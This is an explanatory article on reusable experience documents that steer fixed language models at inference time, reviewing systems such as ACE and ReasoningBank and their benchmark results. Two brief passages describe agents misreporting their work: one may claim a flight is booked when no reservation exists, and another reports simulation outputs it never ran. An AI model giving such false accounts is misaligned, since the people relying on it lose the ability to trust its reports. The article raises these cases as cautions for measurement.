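# Steering fixed language models at inference time with documents written from past experience

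## What an experience document is and how it steers a fixed model

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, and on its context, the text it receives before it starts writing. Developers can change a model's behaviour by retraining it to alter the parameters, which requires data, computing power and access to the model's internals. They can also change its behaviour by editing the context, which only requires writing text.

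An experience document is reusable written guidance that a person or a model has distilled from earlier attempts at tasks, to be placed in a model's context for later ones. It might include a warning that a software library measures distance in samples, not nanometres, because earlier programs got this wrong. The model that receives the document is fixed, meaning that its parameters don't change, so the document influences the model only while it is in the context. Test-time control is the change that the document makes in the fixed model's behaviour. "Control" here means steering outputs, for better or worse, not supervising or containing an AI system.

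Most of the work on these documents concerns agents. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model runs code or a web search, receives the result, and produces its next action. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies tools, files and documents, and carries out the actions the model requests. It also supplies the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and comes before the user's messages.

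A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task, including the model's reasoning, actions, observations and outcome. The outcome is what happened, which may differ from what the agent says happened. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a flight-booking agent may end by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Anyone who distils guidance from trajectories has to check what happened, because a document based on the agent's claims would include procedures that never worked.

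### The formal definition

Wang, Ren and Zhang (2026), in *From Procedural Skills to Strategy Genes*, put the idea into two lines of notation. Let H be a set of trajectories from earlier problem-solving. A distillation procedure φ turns them into a document r:

r = φ(H)

Given a new task x, the fixed model then samples an output y from a probability distribution that depends on both the task and the document:

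y ~ p(y | x, r)

The symbol φ stands loosely for any way of turning records into guidance, including an engineer reading logs and a model summarising its own failures. The second line shows how r controls the output. The model's parameters are fixed, so if the task and sampling settings also stay the same, any systematic difference in the outputs comes from r. Wang and colleagues held those settings constant across their trials, with almost no randomness in the sampling, the same maximum output length, and the same place in the prompt for every document.

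Wang and colleagues count a document as relevant to control only if p(y | x, r) differs measurably from p(y | x, ∅) on a non-negligible share of tasks. Here ∅ means that the model works without a document, which is the no-guidance baseline.

A document can satisfy this inequality by making answers worse as well as by making them better. Irrelevant text might satisfy it too, since almost anything in the context can shift the probabilities a little. Showing improvement requires scoring each output and finding a higher average with the document than without it on the same tasks. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the score is the share of automatic checks that a generated program passes. One long document in their trials raised the score of the weaker of two Gemini models and lowered that of the stronger, so it changed the outputs of both but improved only the weaker model's. To credit an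 improvement to the document's content, an experimenter also has to rule out that any added text would have done the same. Placebo text, which consists of irrelevant words inserted where the document would go, is used to test this.

The definition excludes parameter updates, chat history that only keeps a conversation coherent, and one-off prompt tricks. Prompt tricks are excluded because of where they came from and whether they were meant to be reused, and you can't tell either from the wording. An expert could write from general knowledge the same sentence that a model distils from forty failed runs. Both would steer a fixed model in the same way, but only the distilled sentence is evidence that the distillation works.

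### Cues, steps and warnings in a spectroscopy task

Wang and colleagues work through an example from chemistry. UV-Vis spectroscopy measures how strongly a sample absorbs ultraviolet and visible light at each wavelength, producing a curve with peaks. The model has to write a Python program that reads these curves from files, finds the peaks, and computes the wavelength, height, area and full width at half maximum (FWHM) of each, where FWHM is the width of the peak halfway up. The program must also identify the dominant peak in every sample.

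The difficulty is that find_peaks, the SciPy function usually used for this task, measures the distance between peaks in samples rather than nanometres. If the instrument took a reading every 0.5 nanometres and the task calls for peaks at least 10 nanometres apart, the right setting is 20 samples. A program that passes 10 enforces a gap of only 5 nanometres and can report peaks that it should have discarded. The companion function peak_widths also returns widths in samples, so a program that reports a width of 30 samples as 30 nanometres doubles the true value of 15. Neither error makes the program crash. Wang and colleagues attribute recurring errors of this kind to models misusing the library despite understanding the task at a high level.

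Their remedy is a strategy gene, a template of about 230 tokens that contains keywords, a one-sentence summary, a few strategy steps and items marked AVOID. It has the same three kinds of content as most experience documents, though the names for them vary.

| Kind of content | Purpose | In the spectroscopy gene |
|---|---|---|
| Task-matching cues | Mark the tasks to which the guidance applies | Keywords: UV-Vis, peak detection, FWHM, unit conversion |
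| Strategy steps | Give a short procedure | Detect peaks by prominence (how far each stands out from its surroundings); convert min_distance to sample units first |
| Failure warnings | Name a mistake from earlier attempts | Do not report widths before converting them back to wavelength |

The last row corrects the wording of the published gene, where the third item is labeled AVOID but describes the correct action. Read literally, the original would forbid the conversion, though the surrounding text makes the intention clear enough. A writer could rephrase a step as a warning, or a warning as a step. Converting min_distance, for example, is listed as a step, although it was added to the gene because programs kept getting it wrong.

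The same experience can also be written up as a much longer document. Wang and colleagues compare against one such format, which they call a procedural skill. It runs to about 2,500 tokens and has an overview, a workflow, a list of pitfalls and a section on error handling, along with notes on the software, examples and scripts. Its organisation suits a person who wants to learn or review the method.

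Automatic checks show the effect of single items of guidance. A program that mishandles min_distance may fail the check on the number of peaks and still pass those on file reading and output format. A program that skips the width conversion fails the FWHM checks. So an item of guidance can add a few specific points to a task's score without determining whether the whole program succeeds.

### Fine-tuning, worked examples and retrieved facts

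Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new data and stores what it learns in the parameters. Researchers call this in-weights learning and contrast it with in-context learning, in which a model adapts to the text before it without any change to its parameters. An experience document works entirely in context. People can read it, correct a line, delete the whole document, or give it to a different model. However, it takes up room in the context every time it is used, whereas a fine-tuned model needs no extra text to apply what it learned.

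Experience documents are most similar to worked examples in the prompt. With worked examples, the model has to infer the pattern from solved cases, whereas an experience document puts the pattern into words. *SkillGen* (Ding, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes the trade-off for multi-step tasks. Complete demonstrations of similar tasks are relevant but full of redundant actions. Fragments selected for each step are finer-grained but disconnected. General insights, drawn from comparing successes with failures, are focused but, according to the paper, often too abstract to help with a decision halfway through a task. The spectroscopy gene avoids this problem because its advice names the exact variable to convert. Many documents combine these forms, and the longer format of Wang and colleagues includes examples.

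A system that retrieves facts, such as a customer's address or last week's test results, adds information about the world, but the model still has to work out what to do with it. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of skills for agents, distinguishes stored observations from procedural memory, which concerns how to act. It also requires a skill to have a condition for when it applies, a policy for acting, a condition for when to stop, and an interface through which an agent or another program can call it. Most experience documents don't have all four. By that standard, a strategy gene has only the first two, which puts it somewhere between a skill and a plain prompt template. The word "skill" also covers documents that experts write without using trajectories.

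### From Reflexion to Agent Skills

The current wave of experience documents began with three systems from 2023. In Reflexion, a model writes a reflection on an attempt and keeps it for the next one. Voyager plays the video game Minecraft through a series of increasingly hard tasks, and when it succeeds at a new one, the solution becomes a candidate for a library of reusable code. ExpeL compares successful with failed solutions and writes down general insights. All three were research systems with their own formats. A common file format arrived in October 2025 with Agent Skills. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes skills as folders of instructions, scripts and other resources. It recommends asking the model to record its successful approaches and common mistakes in a skill as it works, so a skill can contain lessons from experience as well as expert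 instructions. Anthropic published the format as an open standard on 18 December 2025. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about the field, reports that the standard's homepage listed Cursor, GitHub and VS Code among its adopters the next day, and that OpenAI had added skills to the documentation of its coding agent Codex by 20 December.

### How the document reaches the model

The simplest arrangement keeps the document in the context all the time. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does this with files named CLAUDE.md, which hold notes on a particular project. This avoids the risk that a retrieval step will miss the guidance. But every request includes the full text, even when it is irrelevant, and models recall information less accurately as their context grows, a decline that Anthropic calls context rot. Instructions can also conflict. When Anthropic's staff read records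 of their own use of Claude Code, they found requests that included both an instruction to add documentation as appropriate and another forbidding comments. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Some of the material, such as the instructions for code review, moved into skills. Because this result concerns general rules for strong models, it tells us little about the value of a specific warning from a failed run.

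Retrieval by similarity loads less text. A separate model converts each stored document into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The harness embeds the new task in the same way and inserts the document with the closest embedding. SkillGen, the system of Ding and colleagues, repeats the search at every step. It takes the agent's latest action, finds the most similar action in a store built from earlier trajectories, and adds what usually comes before and after it. For "go to cabinet", a likely next action is "open cabinet". Tasks with similar wording can still require different procedures. A spectroscopy task whose files already give the minimum peak distance in samples would have an embedding very close to that of the example above, and following the advice to convert the distance would then introduce an error.

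The third arrangement lists documents by name and lets the model decide which to open. Agent Skills work this way. At startup, the harness puts the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt. When a request seems to fit a description, the model runs a command to read that skill's main file, SKILL.md, and can then open further files. In Anthropic's example, a skill for PDF documents keeps its form-filling instructions in a separate file, which the model opens only when there is a form to fill in. The skill also includes a script that extracts form fields, which the model can run without loading the script's text.

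Opening files on demand allows a large library while using little of the context, though exploring files during the task takes time. It also splits the r of the formal definition into two parts. The description is always in the context and serves as the task-matching cues, while the steps and warnings stay in the file and have no effect until the model opens it. A good procedure with a vague description may therefore perform the same as the no-guidance baseline, and an experimenter who looks only at final scores could mistake a loading failure for bad advice. Harnesses often combine the arrangements. For example, Claude Code keeps CLAUDE.md in the context, opens skills when needed, and since 2026 has also saved memories of its work automatically.

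### A Bayesian account of why text can steer a model

Why should a page of text change what a program with frozen parameters does? One influential answer comes from Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. During training, a model learns to continue documents of many kinds, and to continue one well it has to pick up what kind it is. A biography tends to move from name to nationality to occupation, and a few lines are enough to establish the pattern. Xie and colleagues call the hidden pattern a concept. On their account a prompt works as evidence about the concept, and the model's prediction is an average over concepts, each weighted by its probability given the prompt:

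p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

With more examples, the model puts more weight on the concept they share. It then behaves as though it had learned the task, although it has only selected among patterns it already had.

Xie and colleagues proved this for an idealised case. They assumed that the model reproduces its training distribution exactly, that the right concept is among those in the training data, and that each example adds more information about the concept than the prompt's unnatural format removes. They also trained small models on synthetic data with this structure. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, though in some settings the models did better with no examples than with a few.

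Their theory concerns examples. Extending it to written guidance is an analogy, but a useful one. Let the hidden concept be the procedure that the model will follow, and suppose there are only two, a right one and a wrong one. Bayes' rule then has a simple form:

odds of the right procedure, given the document = odds without the document × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the document's text would be if the right procedure applied than if the wrong one did. If the model follows the right procedure with probability 0.6 when it has no document, the odds are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. A document with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises the odds to 6, a probability of about 0.86, while one with a ratio of 1/4 lowers them to 0.375, a probability of about 0.27.

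The size of the effect depends on how often the model already follows the right procedure. A model that follows it 95% of the time rises to about 99% with the good document and falls to about 83% with the bad one, so the bad document has a much larger effect than the good one. A model that starts at 20% rises to 50% with the good document and falls to about 6% with the bad one. On this account, the same text can be valuable to a weak model while giving a strong one almost no benefit.

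The two-procedure version implies that a document favouring the right procedure can never do harm, yet the long spectroscopy-style documents of Wang and colleagues contained correct advice and still lowered the stronger model's average. Explaining that result would require adding further procedures that the surrounding text happens to favour, or a penalty for length and distraction that lies outside Bayes' rule. The account also covers only selection among things the model can already do. It fits the unit conversions well, since any model that can write the program can presumably multiply by 0.5, but it explains less when the document supplies a fact that the training data never contained.

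The odds formula has some direct support as a description of behaviour. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers typical of some personality, such as a narcissist's, and tracked how often its next answer matched. They also pushed the model's internal activations towards or away from that personality. A formula that adds the starting odds, the evidence from the examples and the strength of the push, all on a logarithmic scale, predicted held-out measurements with a correlation of 0.98. As examples were added, the share of matching answers rose slowly, then steeply, then levelled off. The formula needed an adjustment to fit the data because each further example counted for less than the one before, whereas the simple form of the theory weights them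 equally. They fitted averages over many prompts and left open how the network carries out anything like this calculation.

Other evidence counts against taking the account literally. If a model averaged over hidden concepts, its current prediction would equal the average of the predictions it would make after one more observation, weighted by the probability it assigns to each observation. This is called the martingale property. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) cites experiments from 2024 in which language models violated it on synthetic and toy tasks. The experimenters concluded that such models are not Bayesian in general.

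Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave models the complete statistics of an invented world of eight protein classes and the results of up to six experiments, then asked for the probability of each class. When models had to answer immediately, their answers were far from correct. Recent models that could reason in writing first came close to the exact answer, at least when a formula existed. When the problem required simulation, models sometimes reported the output of simulations they had never run. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, stopped doing this when it was given a tool for running code. These results show that a model can apply Bayes' rule when a question calls for it. No one has yet measured whether anything similar happens inside a model as it reads a page of advice, so the figures of 0.86 and 0.27 are best read as an illustration of how evidence and starting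 point combine.

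## Systems that build guidance as they work through tasks

An agent can write its own experience document while it works. It attempts a task, writes down what it learned, and meets the next task with those lessons in its context. Researchers study this by giving the agent a long series of tasks, which they call a task stream. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentStream*, describe the process as a loop around the fixed model. Let S be the store of lessons, which starts empty, and let τ be the trajectory of the latest task together with any feedback on it. After task number t, the system updates the store:

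Sₜ = EVOLVE(Sₜ₋₁, τₜ)

They measure the benefit against the no-guidance baseline, in which the store stays empty.

EVOLVE performs the same function as the distillation procedure φ in the formal definition, but it runs inside a loop. The lessons from one task change how the agent behaves on the next, and EVOLVE draws new lessons from the resulting trajectory. Early lessons, whether useful or mistaken, can therefore affect the quality of later ones.

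The loop also needs a signal of whether an attempt succeeded. Some experimenters supply labels, meaning the correct answers or the results of the benchmark's tests. Others withhold them, so the agent has only what it can observe, such as an error message, and its own assessment of its work.

### Dynamic Cheatsheet and context collapse

*Dynamic Cheatsheet* (2025) introduced an early system of this kind. The model keeps one document of strategies and code snippets. In the system's cumulative mode, the model rewrites the whole document after every problem, without needing labels. This lets it correct and reorganise its notes, but each rewrite can drop something useful.

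*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated payment, music, email and other apps. At step 60 the notes had reached 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model compressed the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the same model scored with no notes. The paper calls this context collapse.

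This is a single case, and the drop below the baseline is a little odd, because a model with 122 tokens of notes ought to perform roughly like a model with none. The cause may be the Dynamic Cheatsheet prompt for AppWorld, which contains long general instructions on analysing problems and writing Python that the baseline prompt lacks. These instructions remain when the notes disappear. Chance variation between runs could also explain part of the drop.

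### How ACE builds a playbook

Zhang and colleagues designed Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) to prevent this collapse. Its document, called a playbook, is a growing list of separate entries. ACE divides the work among three roles. In the main experiments, the same model plays all three with different prompts.

The Generator attempts the task with the playbook in its context. The Reflector then reads the trajectory, the test results and, when labels are available, a reference solution, and diagnoses what went wrong. In an example from the Reflector's prompt, a program had to total payments involving the user's roommates. It tried to identify the roommates by searching payment descriptions for words such as "rent", and got 79.0 instead of 1068.0. According to the diagnosis, it should have used the phone app's contact list, which records who the roommates are.

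The Curator receives the diagnosis and the current playbook, and writes only what the playbook lacks. For the roommate error, it adds an instruction to look up relationships in the phone app and never infer them from payment descriptions. Ordinary code, not a language model, gives the entry an identifier and appends it. ACE also removes near-duplicates by comparing embeddings, and can prune entries when the playbook exceeds a length limit. Because no model rewrites the whole playbook, a single bad summary can't erase it.

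Each entry also has two counters. After an attempt, the Reflector adds a helpful, harmful or neutral tag to each entry that the Generator used, and the counters keep the totals. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (2026) gives an example entry, with 166 helpful tags and no harmful ones, that tells the agent to take identifiers, such as the ID of a music track, from earlier outputs instead of assuming them. The count is weak evidence that the entry improved results, because it records only how often the Reflector tagged the entry as helpful, and a capable model might have done the same thing without the advice. In that study's version of ACE, the acting model never saw the tags and no step removed entries, so a harmful tag would not have kept an entry out of the context.

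ACE can run offline or online. Offline, it makes up to five passes through a training set, and the experimenters then test the finished playbook on held-out tasks. Online, it works through the test tasks, answering each one with its current playbook before learning from that task.

### What ACE achieved on AppWorld

The main AppWorld experiments used the model DeepSeek-V3.1. Each score below averages the share of tasks completed and the share of scenarios in which the agent completed every task, across the benchmark's normal and challenge tasks.

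| Condition | Labels | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | – | 42.4 |
| ACE, offline | Yes | 59.4 |
| ACE, offline | No | 57.2 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, online | No | 51.9 |
| ACE, online, starting with an empty playbook | No | 56.1 |
| ACE, online, starting with a playbook built offline | No | 59.5 |

Labels added only 2.2 points offline. Failing code often produces an error message, so the Reflector can learn a good deal without the reference solution. Zhang and colleagues compare ACE's online score of 59.5 with Dynamic Cheatsheet's 51.9, but that ACE run started with a playbook from offline training. The run that started with an empty playbook scored 56.1, which cuts the lead from 7.6 points to 4.2.

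Most of the benefit seems to come from keeping the entries separate. On the normal tasks, the agent averaged 53.3 without a playbook, 56.9 with ACE but no incremental updates, and 70.3 with ACE and incremental updates. Removing both the Reflector and the repeated passes through the training set had a smaller effect, lowering the overall average from 59.4 to 55.1.

*Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) found a much smaller effect with a newer model, GPT-5.5. A version of ACE that rewrote the playbook after every task scored 80.4%, even though it saw the true label each time. Turning off the rewriting raised the score by 2.0 points, with an uncertainty of the same size. A stronger model may lose less when it rewrites its notes, or these tasks may have depended less on fine detail.

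Adding entries without removing any can fail just as badly. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) followed an ACE agent with an add-only Curator through 1,000 training steps on FiNER, a financial labelling benchmark. The playbook grew to 919 entries and about 147,000 tokens. Accuracy on separate validation tasks peaked at 56.95% after 150 steps, then fell to 6.85%. By the end, 71.8% of the outputs contained no answer that the scoring program could extract, up from 17.6% at the peak. So the agent had mostly stopped answering in the required format, which is a different problem from learning false rules about finance. Zhang and colleagues had limited the playbook to 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 tokens in their own FiNER tests, and accuracy was between 78.3% and 78.6% at all three limits.

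### How ReasoningBank works

ACE puts its whole playbook in the model's context, while ReasoningBank (Ouyang, Yan et al., 2025) stores many small items and shows the model only a few at a time. Each item has a title, a one-sentence description, and a content field containing the lesson.

When a task arrives, the system uses embeddings to find the most similar earlier task and adds that task's items to the system prompt. The prompt instructs the agent to discuss, at each step, whether to use each item. After the attempt, the same model judges the result. On web tasks, it reads the request, the agent's actions, the final state of the page and the agent's answer, and labels the attempt a success or a failure without seeing the correct answer.

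If the verdict is success, the model explains why the approach worked and records the strategy. If the verdict is failure, it reflects on the cause and records a way to avoid it. It can write up to three items and is instructed to keep the lessons general, without mentioning particular websites. The system then adds the items to the store without merging or deleting anything.

In one example, a user asks for the date of their first purchase on a shopping site. Without memory, the agent checks only the table of recent orders and gives the date of the latest purchase. With a lesson from an earlier task, the agent checks the full order history and finds the right date.

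### ReasoningBank's results and the value of failures

Ouyang and colleagues tested the system on WebArena, where an agent completes tasks on websites such as a shop and a forum, and on SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 real software issues. An issue counts as resolved if the agent's code changes pass the tests. The table gives success rates as percentages.

| Model | WebArena, no memory | WebArena, ReasoningBank | SWE-bench Verified, no memory | SWE-bench Verified, ReasoningBank |
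|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 48.8 | 34.2 | 38.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 53.9 | 54.0 | 57.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 46.3 | Not reported | Not reported |

The agents also took fewer steps. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, the average on WebArena fell from 9.7 to 8.3.

Two other systems in the WebArena tests used the same retrieval and storage as ReasoningBank and differed only in what they extracted from a trajectory. Synapse keeps the trajectory itself as an example, while Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) turns successful trajectories into step-by-step routines. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, Synapse scored 42.1%, AWM 44.1% and ReasoningBank 48.8%, which suggests that the difference came from what each system extracted.

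Some of ReasoningBank's advantage comes from learning from failures. On WebArena's 187 shopping tasks, it scored 46.5% when it learned only from successes and 49.7% when it also learned from failures. Adding failures raised Synapse's score from 40.6% to 41.7% but lowered AWM's from 44.4% to 42.2%. The difference makes sense because a routine taken from a failed attempt may only list steps that don't work, whereas ReasoningBank prompts the model to identify the cause of the failure and a way to prevent it.

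However, the changes amount to about six tasks for ReasoningBank and four for AWM. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) later ran a different agent three times on the shopping tasks without memory, and its best and worst runs differed by 3.7 points, so establishing a gain of 3.2 points would require repeated runs.

Lessons from one earlier task helped the agent more than lessons from several. On the same shopping tasks, it succeeded 39.0% of the time without memory, 49.7% with lessons from one earlier task, 46.0% with two, and 44.4% with four. Extra attempts at the same task were more useful. When the model made five attempts and compared them before writing its lessons, the success rate of a randomly chosen attempt rose from 49.7% to 53.0%.

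### Why unreliable feedback hurt one system more

On the shopping tasks, the verdicts of ReasoningBank's judge matched the true outcome only 72.7% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also simulated judges of different accuracy by randomly flipping the true verdicts. Success rates were similar for judges between 70% and 90% accurate, and highest with a perfect judge.

ACE looks more fragile on FiNER, where the model has to label items in financial filings with one of 139 types. Working online with DeepSeek-V3.1, ACE raised accuracy from 70.7% to 76.7% when it had the correct labels but lowered it to 67.3% when it didn't. Zhang and colleagues suggest that unreliable feedback can pollute the playbook. It is unclear why this would hurt ACE when ReasoningBank did well with a judge that was wrong more than a quarter of the time.

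Part of the answer is probably what the agent can observe besides the verdict. A web agent that chooses the wrong filter will see the wrong products. Even if the judge marks the attempt a success, the trajectory contains this evidence, and general advice about using filters can still be sound. In FiNER, a model that picks the wrong type gets no sign of its mistake. If it writes a lesson that treats that choice as correct, it may repeat the error on similar items. The results on Formula, a benchmark of financial calculations where a model can at least recheck its arithmetic, fit this explanation. ACE raised accuracy there from 67.5% to 78.5% without labels, slightly more than the 76.5% it reached with labels.

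A bad lesson also reaches more tasks in ACE than in ReasoningBank, because every entry in ACE's playbook is in the context for every task, while ReasoningBank shows an item only when a new task resembles the one it came from. Yan and colleagues ran both systems without labels on six benchmarks with GPT-5.4, which averaged 45.8% on its own. ACE averaged 47.1% when each benchmark had a separate store, but only 42.4% when all the tasks were shuffled into one stream with a shared store. ReasoningBank rose from 44.2% to 45.4% with the same change, but both averages were below that of GPT-5.4 alone. On AppWorld, where ACE had originally done well, both systems scored below GPT-5.4 alone even with separate stores. Each benchmark contributed only 50 tasks, so ACE had far less experience to draw on than in its offline runs.

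The loss on FiNER may also be specific to one model. Zhang and colleagues repeated the online test without labels on three others:

| Model | No guidance | Dynamic Cheatsheet | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 67.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.6 | 55.8 | 70.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.5 | 70.0 | 75.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.5 | 59.0 | 63.6 |

Dynamic Cheatsheet lowered accuracy with every model, but ACE lowered it only with DeepSeek-V3.1. There is only one reported score for each condition, so it's hard to tell whether ACE's 3.4-point loss is due to chance.

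ACE also lost little accuracy when it was occasionally given harmful lessons. In an offline test on FiNER, Zhang and colleagues instructed the Reflector to produce such lessons at regular intervals. Accuracy was 78.3% with no harmful lessons and 76.1% with one at every fifth step. It fell below the baseline, to 66.7%, only when every step produced a harmful lesson. This suggests that ACE can tolerate bad lessons as long as good ones outnumber them.

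Random errors are also easier to absorb than systematic ones. A simulated judge that flips verdicts at random will sometimes be right about a given kind of task, while a model that misinterprets a financial category may misjudge it every time. Even noise not designed to cause harm can cancel the benefit of learning. In *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026), ACE with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash improved from 79.58% to 90.00% on a spreadsheet benchmark after learning under clean conditions. After learning under one of four kinds of noise, it scored between 74.17% and 83.33% on clean tasks, and two of the four kinds left it below its starting score.

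The most likely explanation is a combination of richer evidence on the web, narrower exposure to bad lessons, and some bad luck with DeepSeek-V3.1. Swapping the two systems' retrieval methods on FiNER while keeping the feedback the same would test this directly.

### Weighting lessons by their contribution

ACE's counters record the Reflector's ratings of lessons, and ReasoningBank retrieves lessons by similarity alone. Neither measures whether a lesson changed the outcome. Two systems from 2026 estimate this by running the same task with and without the lesson.

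Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Feedback*, present one called TQG-Exp. It scores how well the agent carried out each attempt as well as whether it succeeded:

loss = (1 − y) + (1 − PQ)

Here y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. PQ measures the quality of the process. It is above 0 and at most 1, and it falls when the agent takes unusually many steps, tries invalid actions, repeats itself, or makes its first error early. Every success therefore has a loss below 1 and every failure a loss of at least 1, while PQ separates attempts with the same outcome. For example, a success whose only fault is having the most excessive length in its group has a PQ of about 0.37 and a loss of 0.63. A success with no faults has a loss of 0.

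The system attempts each task several times with retrieved lessons and several times without them. The difference in loss, A, estimates what the lessons contributed. It then updates each lesson's utility u:

u ← (1 − β)u + βA

The constant β sets how quickly new evidence replaces old. TQG-Exp chooses lessons for a later task by combining similarity with utility and adding a bonus for lessons it has rarely tried.

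On familiar types of household task in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded 68.57% of the time without lessons, 75.24% with ReasoningBank and 96.19% with TQG-Exp. TQG-Exp also shows the agent successful trajectories from similar tasks, and without these it scored 91.43%. When lessons were weighted by a utility based only on success or failure, the score was 78.81%, below the 84.76% from similarity alone. The paper's explanation is that a strong model often succeeds whatever the lesson, so success reveals little about the lesson's value. With the weaker Qwen3.5-Flash, weighting by outcome was slightly better than similarity, at 76.90% against 75.95%.

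*Memory as Belief* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents BEAM, a system that estimates the probability that a lesson will help with the task at hand, rather than assuming the lesson has one value for all tasks. For example, a recursive method may work on a small programming problem but exhaust the computer's memory on a large one. BEAM represents its uncertainty about each probability with a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe an unknown probability. If all probabilities are equally likely at first, one success in one trial gives an estimate of 2/3 with a great deal of uncertainty, while 97 successes in 100 trials give about 0.96 with very little. BEAM draws a random value from each lesson's distribution and retrieves the lessons with the highest values, so it can still retrieve a lesson whose usefulness is uncertain.

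To assign credit, BEAM reruns the task while leaving out one retrieved lesson at a time:

A = result with all the lessons − result without this one

A lesson gets A = 1 if the agent succeeds with all the lessons but fails without that one, and A = −1 if the agent fails with all of them but succeeds without that one. Comparing against the full set takes account of how lessons work together. In an ablation on three benchmarks, BEAM did worse when it instead compared each lesson on its own with an empty context.

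Across five benchmarks, BEAM raised the average score of DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 48.24% to 53.44% and that of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 48.56% to 54.57%. On the programming benchmark with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, four of the five memory systems compared with BEAM scored lower than the model did without memory. BEAM's estimates come from a second, smaller component that it trains while working through tasks, so the system doesn't learn through text alone, even though the model that performs the tasks stays fixed. BEAM also needs a reliable score for every rerun, so it can't help much when feedback is scarce.

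Both systems add a lesson first and evaluate it later, whereas other methods accept an edit only after it passes a validation test.

### What a task stream cannot isolate

When a system builds guidance as it works through a stream of tasks, any gain may depend on the order of the tasks. Ye and colleagues tested ReasoningBank and AWM with GPT-5-mini on three web benchmarks, running each setting three times. On WebArena in its default order, ReasoningBank added 1.5 points to a baseline of 54.8%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). That order tends to run from easy to hard. In some parts of the benchmark, the agent without memory succeeded on about 75% of the early tasks and under 40% of the later ones. When they shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank fell 4.5 points below the baseline.

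Errors in judging success can't explain this loss, because Ye and colleagues gave the system the true outcomes. They read the stored items and found repeated advice to use APIs, which an agent confined to a web browser can't call. Better information about the environment and the tasks recovered 31% of the loss. Their model was also stronger to begin with, scoring 55.3% without memory on the 684 tasks from the original study, where Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 53.9% with ReasoningBank.

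Other experiments confirm that order matters. On ALFWorld, *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) found a standard deviation of 1.8 points from task order and 1.1 from the model's random sampling. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), a different method performed best under each of three orderings of the same five learning episodes.

Repeated runs in many orders would give a more reliable average, but experimenters still couldn't tell which part of the system produced it. If an experimenter improves only the retrieval step, the agent sees different lessons, acts differently and therefore writes different lessons. After a hundred tasks, the old and new systems may have little stored text in common, and any difference in their scores reflects retrieval, writing and content together. The same problem arises if the experimenter changes only the model that writes the lessons.

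Some of the experiments above avoid part of this problem. ACE's offline mode stops updating the playbook before testing, so every test task uses the same one. One of ACE's offline tests, on FiNER, varied the model used as the Reflector and kept DeepSeek-V3.1 in the other two roles. Accuracy was 76.6% with GPT-OSS-120B as the Reflector, 78.3% with DeepSeek-V3.1 and 78.5% with GPT-5.1, so the Reflector's strength mattered little in that test. The comparison of ReasoningBank with Synapse and AWM uses the same retrieval method for all three, but each system still builds its own store.

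The comparison with no memory is harder to interpret because ReasoningBank prompts the agent to discuss each item before it acts. This could help just by making the agent think longer, whatever the items contain. Synapse and AWM used the same retrieval mechanism and gained less, so the instruction is unlikely to account for the whole improvement. Replacing the retrieved items with placebo text would have shown how much of the improvement came from their content.

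## Choosing and writing guidance by its measured effect

Retrieval by similarity, which ReasoningBank uses, can pick the wrong document for a task. *CompSkill* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for the share of one neighbourhood's Airbnb listings that had a flexible cancellation policy. Similarity search returned a guide to the right database, but the guide explained how to look up single records, and the task required counting across many. Two models failed with this guide but succeeded with one about analysing listings.

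A near miss like this can do more harm than irrelevant text. On ToolQA, a benchmark of questions that agents answer by querying databases, Shen and colleagues replaced the correct guide with another guide to the same database, and success fell by 17 to 25 percentage points. Replacing it with an unrelated document lowered success by only 8 to 16 points. Presumably an agent can ignore a document about hotel bookings but will follow a plausible procedure for the wrong operation.

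The alternative is to run the fixed model with the guidance, score the results, and use those scores to choose or improve the guidance. In the notation of the formal definition, the aim is to find the document r with the highest average score R:

maximise over r: average of R(y) across tasks x, where y ~ p(y | x, r)

Each method below can only estimate that average over all future tasks, because it uses a limited number of runs. A useless document can therefore look good by luck.

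### Editing a document and keeping what passes

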